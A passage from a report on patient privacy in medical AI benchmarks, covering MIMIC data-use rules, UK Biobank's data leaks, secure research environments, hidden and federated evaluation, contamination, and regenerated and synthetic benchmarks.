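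NIH's rule protects patients better against models that memorise their training data, but it makes research harder to check. If a team reports a high score and then deletes its model, nobody can rerun the test. NIH presents the limits as temporary, pending further guidance, and asked for ideas in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). The rule does not apply to MIMIC.

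### What researchers have done

Some teams keep everything in-house. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, for example, used MIMIC-IV without sending any clinical text, even de-identified, to an outside company. This is the easiest approach to defend, but it rules out any commercial model whose maker won't let hospitals run it themselves.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, researchers wanted to convert MIMIC-IV tables into a standard format for exchanging health records. They sent outside models only descriptions of how the tables were organised and reference material on the format, and kept patients' values out of the prompts. This works for a task about table structure, but not for testing whether a model can understand a discharge summary, because the test has to include the summary.

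Most of the other MIMIC studies here used a contracted cloud service. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines of mental health patients' histories from MIMIC-III notes, used Claude through Bedrock and Gemini through Vertex AI, on the grounds that neither service retained the data or trained on them. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026) cites the 2023 guidance for its use of MIMIC-IV. Researchers may prefer the 2023 guidance because it names services they can use, but citing only that version does not show that a study met the 2025 requirement.

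*Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* mostly used services that PhysioNet had suggested in 2023. But it also sent MIMIC-IV data to the AI company Cohere, whose models were not on those services, and occasionally used OpenAI's own API, which the 2023 guidance specifically forbade. The researchers judged Cohere safe because it was HIPAA compliant, stored data on Google Cloud and did not train on the data after an opt-out. Under the 2025 guidance, storing the prompts would be a reason to reject the service.

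Chen and colleagues built GPAGENTBENCH-2K with records from a network of family doctors rather than from PhysioNet. They de-identified the cases, used Gemini to put them into a standard format, and tested commercial models through the makers' APIs. The network's terms determine whether this was permissible. A team that did the same with MIMIC would need to meet PhysioNet's conditions for each company whose model it used.

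A model provider's terms of service cannot replace the dataset's terms. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, which used MIMIC-IV among other datasets, states that it used OpenAI's and Google's models "in compliance with their terms of service". Those terms cover what a customer may do with the model and do not give permission to send MIMIC notes to it.

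*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) gives the most careful account. It tested 13 models on questions about MIMIC-III reports, and it cites both versions of the guidance and states the zero-retention requirement. Its public code contains no report text and picks example questions from the restricted files each time it runs, so only people with PhysioNet access can reproduce the prompts. The team also withholds any model output that quotes a report.

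Nobody appears to have audited how often papers comply with PhysioNet's guidance. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) summarises the closest evidence, a review of 464 studies that used patient information with language models. More than a third of the studies reported no measures to protect the information, and almost none assessed the risk of re-identification. Some of those teams may have taken precautions without describing them. An auditor of MIMIC papers would also have to rely on what the papers report, because the retention settings are in the researchers' private accounts. PhysioNet could make auditing easier by asking authors to publish the service, model, dates and retention setting they used.

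### The Weill Cornell incident

On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that people had entered patient information into AI tools during radiology research, without patients' permission and against its privacy policies. The data came from imaging records at Weill Cornell and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. The incident did not involve a released benchmark, so it is not evidence that datasets like MIMIC leak.

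Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, lists what the information included:

- medical record numbers and the numbers that identify each scan
- dates and times of service
- names of facilities and clinicians
- diagnoses, treatment plans, past procedures and other clinical details

The data did not include patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers or financial details. It was still not de-identified, because it contained record numbers and exact dates, which Safe Harbor requires to be removed. Anyone with access to the hospital's systems, but no one else, could look up a patient by record number.

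Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It reported no sign of misuse. A Taiwanese news report, *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), dates the uploads to between 10 and 20 June and the discovery to 6 September, at least 11 weeks later. By then a 30-day log would have expired, but an uploaded file might still have been there, so how much was left to delete depends on the tools used.

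Ethics approval does not prevent accidental uploads. Loma Linda University Health (2026) in California disclosed that someone had accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform in May, during a study that its review board had approved. The file may have included record numbers, birth dates and details of orthopaedic care. Similar incidents happen outside research. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports one from October. 葉 describes a worker at a mental health facility in Washington State who used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names. In a survey that 葉 cites, 40% of hospital staff had noticed colleagues using unapproved AI tools, and 20% admitted using one themselves.

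## Keeping the records in place and bringing the analysis to them

A secure research environment is a computer system where approved users analyse records. It is meant to stop them from copying the records out, and so from posting them on public sites or pasting them into outside AI tools. In Britain it is also called a trusted research environment or a secure data environment.

### How a secure research environment works

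A researcher submits a project plan, and the organisation that controls the data decides whether to approve the project and the people named in it. Each approved person gets a login and works through a web browser or remote desktop, using statistical software and programming languages installed inside the system. They can see the data or results on screen but normally can't save them to their own machine. To take out a table or chart, they put it in a holding area, often called an airlock, where a person or a program checks that it does not reveal anything about an individual.

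British data holders often describe these controls with the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics in 2003. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the UK government's new guidance on human genomic data also centres on the framework.

| Part of the framework | Risk | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
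| Safe projects | Someone uses the records for a purpose that patients would reject | A committee approves each project |
| Safe people | A user is careless or dishonest | Identity checks, training and a contract |
| Safe data | A user recognises a patient | De-identification, and only the data the project needs |
| Safe settings | Copies reach people nobody approved | Personal logins, no downloads, limited internet access |
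| Safe outputs | A results file contains patients' details | A check before anything leaves |

PhysioNet's credentialed downloads cover people and data, and projects only lightly. The setting and the outputs are left to the user.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is a system for analysing patient records held by general practitioners (GPs) in England. Researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it in 2020 with the companies that supply GPs' record software. The records stay in those companies' data centres, and researchers never browse them.

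In OpenSAFELY, a researcher whose project NHS England has approved writes an analysis program on their own computer and tests it on artificial data. They then send the program to the data centre, which runs it on the real records. The researcher can view the resulting tables inside the system, but trained staff check them before release, mainly for small counts that could identify a person. OpenSAFELY publishes the programs and a log of every run, so outsiders can see what each team did with the data.

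In the first large study, published in *Nature* in 2020, Williamson and colleagues linked the records of about 17 million adults to 10,926 Covid-19-related deaths. The study showed that researchers could do useful work on routine records at that scale without receiving a copy of them.

The same design could test an AI model that makes predictions from coded records. It would not work for most benchmarks built from MIMIC's notes, because OpenSAFELY does not offer researchers GPs' free text, and a physician has to read a discharge summary to write a good question about it. Building such benchmarks requires an environment where researchers can see individual records, and those environments depend much more on checking what researchers take out.

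### UK Biobank's downloaded copies

UK Biobank had a secure platform but no such check. Unlike the patients in MIMIC, its 500,000 participants volunteered, joining between 2006 and 2010. They gave samples, answered questions about their health, and consented to let academic and commercial researchers around the world use their data. They also agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health through linked records, so the data include diagnoses from hospital stays. UK Biobank removes names, exact birth dates and unedited free text before researchers see the data.

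From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that required them to keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it when the project ended. More than 4,000 projects had received copies by mid-2024, according to the oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026).

Some of those copies ended up on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because researchers uploaded participants' data along with the code that journals often ask them to publish. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, says the first case it found dates from 2022. UK Biobank was sending GitHub legal takedown notices in 2025, and had sent at least 80 by March 2026, when *The Guardian* investigated. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, describe one exposed file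 containing millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication, and daily automated searches of code repositories, according to Collins (2026). These measures should catch many careless uploads. But a takedown removes only the copy on that site, and the oversight committee acknowledges that others may have already copied the files.

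### The listings on Xianyu

In August 2024, UK Biobank made its cloud platform the normal way to use its data. It marked its own files there as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had created, without any check on whether those files contained participants' records.

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found over 160 listings that mentioned it, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and UK Biobank traced the data associated with them to its own releases:

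- The first offered tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login.
- The second included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller had been issued to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the screenshot came to be in the listing.
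- The third came from a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital, who had also used a registered researcher's account, according to the hospital's lead researcher.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the data on the platform and then exported them as if they were results. This explanation fits the gap in the platform's controls, but it relies heavily on accounts from the hospitals, which the committee could not verify. It is weakest for the second listing, where the source of the data is still unclear.

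Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that no data were sold through them, though that is also hard to confirm. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participant data connected with the third listing, so at least one seller could supply real data.

A year earlier, medConfidential (2025), a British campaign group for medical privacy, had quoted a letter from some of UK Biobank's own users warning that a malicious user of its cloud system, the Research Analysis Platform (RAP), "could trivially export data from RAP in several different ways". In March 2026, the month before the listings came to light, medConfidential objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform apparently had no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

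UK Biobank claimed to follow the Five Safes but interpreted two of them loosely. It cited the security terms in its contract as safe settings and its staff's review of researchers' publications as safe outputs. That review comes too late to stop researchers from taking data, because they can do so before a paper appears.

### What the contract, the login and the export control each missed

The GitHub uploads and the Xianyu listings got past different controls.

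| Control | What it was supposed to do | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Forbid sharing and selling, and require deletion | Data posted with code, data offered for sale, and about 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion |
| Login | Admit only registered researchers | Two people who used colleagues' accounts |
| Export control | Keep participants' records on the platform | Modified copies that the platform treated as results |

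After the breach, the contract gave UK Biobank grounds to ban the hospitals. It also lets UK Biobank audit whether institutions have deleted their copies, a right that PhysioNet's agreement for MIMIC does not include. But UK Biobank can enforce the contract only if it discovers a breach, and it learned of this one from a tip. Its own monitoring had not flagged any of the listings, and the independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have known without the tip.

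Stronger identity checks might have kept out the two people who used borrowed accounts. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but a colleague who lends a password may lend the second code too. Stronger checks also would not stop a registered researcher from exporting the same tables.

A working export check could have stopped both, so it was the most important missing control. But it would not have covered copies downloaded before the platform became compulsory. About 1,200 projects still held such copies in April 2026, and the last of these projects are due to end by April 2027.

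Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight has to continue after a researcher gets access. This is persuasive, since the problems came after UK Biobank had vetted the institutions and approved the projects. But UK Biobank already required each institution to declare every year that it was complying with the contract, so oversight also has to cover what leaves the system.

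### Could anyone identify the participants?

UK Biobank says that after 14 years it has no evidence of anyone identifying a participant against their will. Collins accepts that the possibility can never be completely removed, but argues that an attacker would need specific matching information from another source and would have to know that it belonged to the participant.

*The Guardian* showed how this could happen. A participant gave its journalists some details about her health, which they used to find her record in the exposed data. Rocher and Morley stress that two easily known facts were enough. They also cite research showing that records are often unique even in an incomplete dataset. Collins replies that this was not a failure of UK Biobank's approach, because the participant chose to share the details.

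Her cooperation made the test ethical and let the journalists confirm the result, but it matters less than Collins suggests because a relative or an employer might know the same facts without asking her. Still, one success does not show how many of the 500,000 participants could be identified this way.

UK Biobank's record of no known re-identification cases is weak evidence of safety. The oversight committee expresses this record as "<1 in 500,000 over a period of 14 years", but the figure reflects only the cases UK Biobank has heard about and is not a measured risk. Someone who recognised a colleague in a leaked file would have little reason to report it. The committee concludes that hard evidence on re-identification is lacking and recommends commissioning outside research that takes new AI models into account.

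### The suspension and the slow return

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April 2026, the day a minister told the House of Commons about the listings. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen it in early May.

In a message to participants, Collins described a modest first plan, promising a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit makes it harder to take a whole database, but a small file can still hold thousands of diagnoses, and a thief can split a large table into pieces and export them over time.

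In June the oversight committee set a stricter condition, that the platform stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs. UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it has been buying an automated system that uses AI to inspect files. Trained models are the hardest outputs to check, because a checker can look through a table for participants' records but cannot find them by reading the numbers inside a model. The committee warned that someone could later prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data.

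Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September. At first, researchers could analyse data but not download results. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and deletions would regain access. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explains that the government departments and other bodies that supply health outcome data also had to be satisfied with the platform's security.

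September passed without a general reopening. On 22 October, Collins reported that an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The most recent sign of progress is the University of Manchester's invitation, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), which describes the dataset as "reopening" and promises news of the staged return on 16 December. Researchers have lost at least six months of work on the platform, and the automated export check is still to come.

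Some research may never be practical on the platform. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, the imaging researcher Louise Thomas says that developing new ways to analyse scans can take months of computing, which is not feasible there. UK Biobank had given about 200 institutions exemptions from the ban on downloads. Each exemption creates another copy of the data outside UK Biobank's control, but refusing them all would end some legitimate work.

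By 22 May, only 158 of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Withdrawal keeps their data out of future research but does not recover copies that have already leaked.

### Hidden test sets

A developer can find out how well a model performs without seeing the test records. With a hidden test set, the developer sends the model to the organisation that holds the records, which runs it and returns a score. This protects patients and prevents contamination. The records of patients whom the MIMIC team keeps back as an internal test set could be used this way.

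The University of Washington tried the method on hospital records in the Patient Mortality Prediction DREAM Challenge, a competition to predict which patients would die within 180 days of their last visit. Teams submitted their programs as containers, packages that include all the software a program needs to run. The organisers ran each container on synthetic records first, then trained and tested it on real ones behind the university's firewall.

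Bergquist and colleagues reported the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2023. Twenty-five teams from ten countries trained models on the records of more than 1.1 million patients. The organisers tested the models on patient data they collected over the following year, so the answers did not exist when the teams wrote their programs. The best model had an AUC of 0.947. This is good evidence that outsiders can build and test a model on records they never see, although these records were structured and all came from one health system.

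Hidden tests can also use clinical notes. MedHELM, a Stanford-led collection of tests for medical AI, includes private datasets from the university's own hospitals. Anyone can read the models' scores on them, but outsiders cannot download the test items.

### MedPerf and federated evaluation

A model may do well on one hospital's patients and badly on another's. Federated evaluation measures this by sending the same model to many hospitals. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients' records and returns only the scores.

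MedPerf is free software for organising such tests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that produces AI benchmarks, coordinates it, and Karargyris and colleagues described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. A test has five steps:

1. A committee chooses the task. It supplies one program that puts each hospital's data into a common format and another that calculates the scores.
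2. Each hospital prepares its own cases and reference answers, then registers a description of the dataset on MedPerf's server. The patients' data stay at the hospital.
3. Developers register their models as containers.
4. The hospital downloads each model, runs it on its own computers and compares the output with the reference answers.
5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to send them to the server.

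The server therefore coordinates the test without receiving any scans or notes. The hospital still has to trust the containers, since a badly written or malicious program could send data out. Running them on a machine with no internet connection removes most of that risk.

The largest early use of MedPerf was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge, in which models outlined brain tumours on MRI scans. The organisers evaluated 41 models at 32 healthcare sites on six continents. Zenk and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that the models worked well on average at hospitals whose data they had not been trained on, but that some failed badly on particular kinds of data.

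Those failures are the best argument for testing at many sites, because a single hospital could easily have missed them. They also show a weakness of the method, because a developer who learns that a model did badly in one city cannot open the scans to find out why and must rely on staff there to investigate. The model may not be the cause, since every model will look worse at a site where doctors draw the edge of a tumour differently from doctors elsewhere.

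Federated evaluation would be harder with clinical notes than with scans. Doctors at 32 hospitals can all outline a tumour by the same written instructions, but their notes may be in different languages and follow different local habits. Each hospital would need clinicians to write questions and check answers, and the questions might be harder at some hospitals than at others. The brain tumour study shows that federated evaluation works for scans, but it is much weaker evidence that scores on notes from different hospitals would be comparable.

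### Model weights, unseen errors and leaking scores

To run a model itself, a hospital needs the model's weights, or parameters. Makers of the leading commercial models generally refuse to share them, because anyone who has them can copy the product. The hospital can instead send its test notes to the maker's online service under a contract, but this raises the questions about logs and retention again and exposes the test to the maker.

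Another option is confidential computing, in which special hardware runs the model on the records while hiding the weights from the hospital and the records from the developer. Both sides must trust the hardware and whoever set it up. Without this or a similar arrangement, a strict hidden test can compare only models with open weights, which would leave out many of the models hospitals are considering buying.

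Outsiders also cannot inspect the test, which is a serious drawback for benchmarks made from notes because mistakes in them are common. For example, clinicians had to correct about a third of GPT-4's answers for EHRNoteQA. If a hidden benchmark contains errors like those, a developer with a low score cannot tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong. It would help a lot if independent clinicians reviewed the items inside a secure environment and published the error rate they found, though readers would still have to trust their review.

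Even scores can reveal facts about patients. Suppose a hospital asks models which of 100 patients have HIV and returns exact scores. A developer submits a model that answers "no" every time and gets 97%, which reveals that three patients have HIV. The developer then submits a second model that answers "yes" only for a 43-year-old harbour pilot with a broken hip. If exactly one patient fits that description and the score rises to 98%, the developer has learned that this patient has HIV without seeing the records.

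A hospital can make this attack much harder by limiting the number of submissions, rounding the scores and refusing to report results for small groups. Rounding alone is not enough. Rounding to the nearest five points would still give 95% in the first case and 100% in the second, because the two scores fall on either side of a rounding boundary. The hospital would also need to limit repeated submissions or inspect the models. These precautions hinder honest developers, who often want detailed scores to find out where a model fails.

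Finally, somebody has to pay for the service for as long as people want to use it. Staff must install each new model, fix containers that crash and provide graphics cards, and in a federated test, every hospital must do this. Downloaded files remain usable if the publisher runs out of money, but once a hidden test closes, nobody can test new models on the same patients and compare their scores with the old ones.

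## What open release gains and what it costs

Openly releasing an evaluation dataset lets people outside the project rerun the analysis, check the answers and sometimes find mistakes that others missed. They can't do this if the test is hidden and they see only the score. But every copy of the patient records they hold adds to the risk of a leak.

### Errors that outsiders found

Shared records have allowed researchers to find a serious flaw in studies that predict what will happen to hospital patients. The flaw is the use of diagnosis codes as model inputs, because hospitals generally assign these codes after the stay ends. A model meant to predict on the second day whether a patient will die may be using a code for a cardiac arrest that happened on the fifth. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examined the problem in MIMIC-IV and found that it was common in studies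 built on MIMIC. Using the codes can inflate a model's score while leaving the model useless at the bedside, where the codes do not exist yet. The researchers suspect that studies of private hospital data have the same problem, but they cannot check.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) looks for a related fault in newer tests that use simulated patients. The team ran every model on a server restricted to credentialed members and released no patient's text.

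Both audits relied on MIMIC-IV, which is under controlled access, so neither needed open release. It mattered that independent teams could get the data without asking the researchers whose work they might criticise. This is good evidence for giving many people access, but it does little to support allowing anonymous downloads.

Sharing can also help expose fraud. According to Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026) in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, EXCLI Journal wants authors to supply individual measurements because its editors have, in rare cases, had serious reason to suspect that a study rested on invented data. But three groups of authors recently told the journal that their institutions' rules forbade them to provide patients' data.

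Sachinidis and colleagues judged the risk by imagining an insurer, an employer and an acquaintance, each trying to learn something harmful from a published table of laboratory values. They concluded that such attempts were very unlikely to succeed, except in small studies or those with rare or stigmatising findings. The journal will therefore generally ask for routine values from large studies and accept restrictions on more distinctive data. A discharge summary is clearly the more distinctive kind. Sachinidis and colleagues' main example of valuable, well-protected data is UK Biobank, which had closed its platform six months earlier because of the Xianyu listings.

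### Many papers, mostly on the same patients

Many researchers use shared patient records. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* (Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2026) found 1,150 publications on MIMIC-IV from 2021 to 2024. Public collections also give small teams more patients to study. *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models*, a review of intensive care research, found that about 32% of the studies it covered used MIMIC or eICU, another American collection, and that studies using public databases tended to be larger.

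The number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* reports that most studies looking for associations found statistically significant results. That could easily happen if many teams test many questions on the same patients and publish the significant results. The same review found that China and the United States produced the most papers, so PhysioNet's 2025 block, which covered China, affected one of the two countries that had used such data most.

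Despite all this activity, most tests of medical language models involve no patients' records. Stanford HAI cites a review in *JAMA* which found that only 5% of studies evaluating these models in health care used such records. A later and much larger count gives a higher figure. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, sorted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025:

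| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

The rise from 5% to 23% is not necessarily a trend, because the two reviews may have counted patient data differently and the second used language models to do the sorting.

When researchers do use records, they often use MIMIC. It was the most common source in *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, where 10 of 22 studies used it. Stanford HAI says the vast majority of published results come from either MIMIC or private data.

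### What one hospital's records leave out

MIMIC's patients all went to one large teaching hospital, and many were very ill. Du and colleagues warn that scores on PhysAssistBench, which they built from MIMIC-IV, may not carry over to community hospitals, other countries or populations with different diseases. The benchmark's English and Mandarin versions are both based on the same English notes from Boston, so the Mandarin version can test whether a model can handle questions in Mandarin, but not whether it could handle a Chinese hospital's records.

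MIMIC also lacks records of the years of care between hospital stays, so it is a poor test for a model that helps manage diabetes over a decade. Stanford HAI offers its own datasets partly to fill this gap. It also notes that MIMIC users usually choose their own training and test patients, so two published scores may come from different patients. Stanford fixed the split between training and test patients in all three of its datasets.

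*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) found a different gap in benchmarks for consumer chatbots. Of the 18,707 questions it classified from six public benchmarks, only 110 (0.6%) contained text copied from a medical record, and 5.2% included laboratory results. Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the questions, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Older adults appeared in 4.6% of the questions, although Americans over 65 visit doctors about three times as often as those aged 18 to 44.

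GPT-5.2 did most of the classifying, and two physicians who checked a sample of 80 questions found 97% of its labels reasonable. The count of older adults is probably too low, because many people ask health questions without giving their age. The Apple team did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics, but argues that these benchmarks provide almost no evidence either way.

A developer who relies on public tests therefore has many questions that include no patient records, and records that come largely from one hospital's sickest patients. The developer can learn little from either about how well a model would answer an 80-year-old who pastes a clinic letter about her diabetes into a chatbot. Records from ten more hospitals and clinics might help her, but making MIMIC easier to download would not.

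### Can too little sharing harm patients?

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue that slowing medical AI is a greater threat to patients than the small chance that someone will identify them from de-identified records. Doctors around the world follow guidelines based mostly on studies of white men in a few rich countries. Records from elsewhere could correct this, but stricter privacy rules make sharing more expensive, and the poorest health systems are the least able to pay. As a result, software works worst for the people missing from the data.

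Stricter privacy rules could plausibly leave some countries missing from datasets, but Seastedt and colleagues concede that no data directly support this claim. They also describe unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and expensive record systems in Uganda and its neighbours, problems that looser privacy rules would not fix.

They also tried to find out how often anyone had identified a patient from open health data. A PubMed search returned 65 papers, which contained few such reports. They then searched more than 10,000 American news publications from September 2016 to September 2021 for words such as "re-identification" and "deanonymize". Of the 186 stories they found, 143 discussed the danger in theory, 20 covered research and 23 described actual cases, none of which involved health data. Meanwhile, hackers were stealing millions of records that still included patients' names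 from hospital servers.

The search is decent evidence that such identifications did not regularly become public scandals in the United States. Like UK Biobank's record of no known cases, it's much weaker evidence that they were rare, because someone who recognises a patient has little reason to say so. The search could also have missed news reports that didn't use any of its terms.

Known cases of re-identification also fell outside the search. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions. The broadcaster matched one record to published obituaries, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died, contacted her family and broadcast the story. Sweeney's matches in Washington State, eight of which the patients confirmed, came before the search period.

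A simple calculation shows how little an absence of reports can prove. Suppose that one identification in 20 ever becomes public, and that 20 have happened. The chance that none of them has become public is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Finding no reports would therefore not be a good reason to rule out 20 cases. Nobody knows what share of cases becomes public. In *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, 18 members of the British public heard evidence and questioned the experts who presented it. The experts could not tell them how likely someone was to identify a patient from free-text clinical notes, because hospitals had shared so few of them.

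The search is also hard to use as a defense of open release because Seastedt and colleagues' main example of successful sharing is MIMIC, whose users must sign an agreement. If few people have misused it, the controls may be part of the reason. The team wants heavy penalties for anyone who tries to identify patients, which are hard to impose if nobody knows who downloaded the file. Their argument strongly supports approving researchers faster and helping poorer hospitals contribute, but gives little support for removing the approval requirement.

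### Contamination

Limiting access also helps keep test items out of models' training data, so benchmark authors would have a reason to do it even if nobody could identify a patient.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), which used MIMIC-III notes, could not rule out contamination. OpenAI does not disclose what it trained GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b on, and either model may have been trained on MIMIC-III or something derived from it. MIMIC-III has circulated for a decade, so controlled access does not guarantee that the data stayed out of training sets. Controlled access keeps the data from programs that collect training text from public web pages, unless a user carelessly uploads it to one.

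*ClinicalBench* controls access to the notes but publishes the answers. This makes some sense for privacy but does nothing to prevent contamination, because a model can score well by memorising the questions and answers alone. Evaluators can check for this by asking the questions with the notes removed. If a model still gets a particular patient's doses and dates right, it has probably seen the answers.

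### BRIE, a benchmark that can be regenerated

Instead of guarding one set of questions for ever, a hospital can keep making new ones. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, built a system for this at Stanford and used it to produce a benchmark called BRIE. Its questions are ones that a doctor might ask about a patient's history when admitting them to hospital. The system works in three steps:

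1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turns the patient's earlier notes into a list of short, dated facts and removes repetitions.
2. The model reads the doctor's admission note to see what matters on this occasion. It then writes questions that the earlier facts can answer.
3. It drafts 15 questions for each patient and keeps the best 10.

The team started with 75 patients and 750 questions, then dropped 75 questions that lacked complete reviews. That left 675 questions about 68 patients, who had 63,878 notes between them. Fifteen physicians reviewed the questions and answers, and two of them reviewed each pair. They judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant, but thought only 73% sounded like something a doctor would say.

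The final benchmark has 508 questions. Each question had to be relevant, and at least one of the two reviewers had to find nothing missing, invented or irrelevant in its answer. The rule is fairly lenient, since the other reviewer might have objected. In 116 cases, the two disagreed about whether the answer was complete.

Recall here means the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer, which differs from its meaning in de-identification. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall of the nine models, at 0.78. In a sample of answers, the patient's notes supported more than 99% of the facts the models gave, so the main problem was leaving facts out. Models left out more when the answer was spread over several hospital visits.

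Some of these omissions are due to the reference answers. Physicians accepted at least one other reading, with its own answer, for 87 of 100 sampled questions. When the team scored each response against the accepted answer it matched best, average recall rose by 0.12.

The team then ran the system again on 100 patients admitted in 2026 and produced 1,000 new questions, which no physician reviewed. It tested one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on the old and new questions:

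| Set | Questions | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Final benchmark | 508 | 0.73 |
| Same patients, before physicians removed questions | 675 | 0.73 |
| New patients, no physician review | 1,000 | 0.70 |

The difficulty barely changed, which is impressive for questions that took no physician time. Training a model on the old answers would help it little on the new patients. New questions also reflect changes in how doctors write notes.

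But the experiment did not show that regeneration can detect a contaminated model. BRIE had not yet been released, so Qwen presumably had not memorized its answers. A direct test would be to train a model on the old set and check whether its advantage disappeared on the new one. The team also removed a quarter of the first 675 questions after physicians reviewed them, and a similar share of the new ones may be just as poor. Similar average scores do not rule this out. All the patients came from Stanford, so the system still needs to be tested on another hospital's notes.

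Regenerating the dataset also puts more patients' privacy at risk, because every new set needs new patients. If Stanford published a new set each year, more patients would be exposed each time, and the earlier patients' notes would stay in circulation after the questions based on them had lost much of their value. Stanford could avoid this by keeping the new sets inside the hospital and publishing only the scores.

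Cahoon and colleagues have made their code public but plan to control access to the records on Redivis by requiring a signed agreement and CITI training, as with Stanford's earlier datasets. They replaced identifiers with surrogates, but half the patients have at least 400 notes and one has 9,319, so the case for strict terms is even stronger than it was for MedAlign.

### Invented patients

Synthetic records could remove the need to choose between privacy and open release. The safest kind does not imitate real patients' notes. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) created 1,268 patients from medical exam questions, flashcards and reference documents, and anyone may download the public part of its benchmark.

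The team extracted the diagnoses and symptoms from each exam question, then joined questions about similar people into one history. In one case, it combined a question about a 52-year-old man with two about 58-year-old men because all three men had diabetes and kidney injury. The resulting patient has a burst appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure eight months after that. A language model, Kimi 2.5, wrote the linking details. Most of the answer key comes from the source questions, so it does not depend on what a doctor remembered to write down.

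To test whether the invented records looked real, the team mixed five of them with five from MIMIC-IV and showed all ten to ten physicians. Their 100 judgements were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The team had first put the real records into the same format as the invented ones and removed sections that only one kind contained. This was fair, because the layout would otherwise have given the answer away, but the physicians never compared the invented records with untouched hospital notes. The test also covered only five of the 1,268 invented records.

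One task is to list the patient's diagnoses. Scores combine recall and precision, give more weight to severe diagnoses, and have a maximum of 1. Kimi 2.5 scored highest of the ten models, at 0.73. Seven physicians did the task for 13 of the patients and averaged 0.66, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89. Kimi 2.5 may have had an advantage because it had also extracted the diagnoses on which the answer key was based.

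The results of the summarising task are harder to trust. The best model scored 0.55, while the physicians averaged 0.05. Doctors summarise charts every day, so a score that low suggests the answer key rewards something other than a good clinical summary, perhaps a long list of findings.

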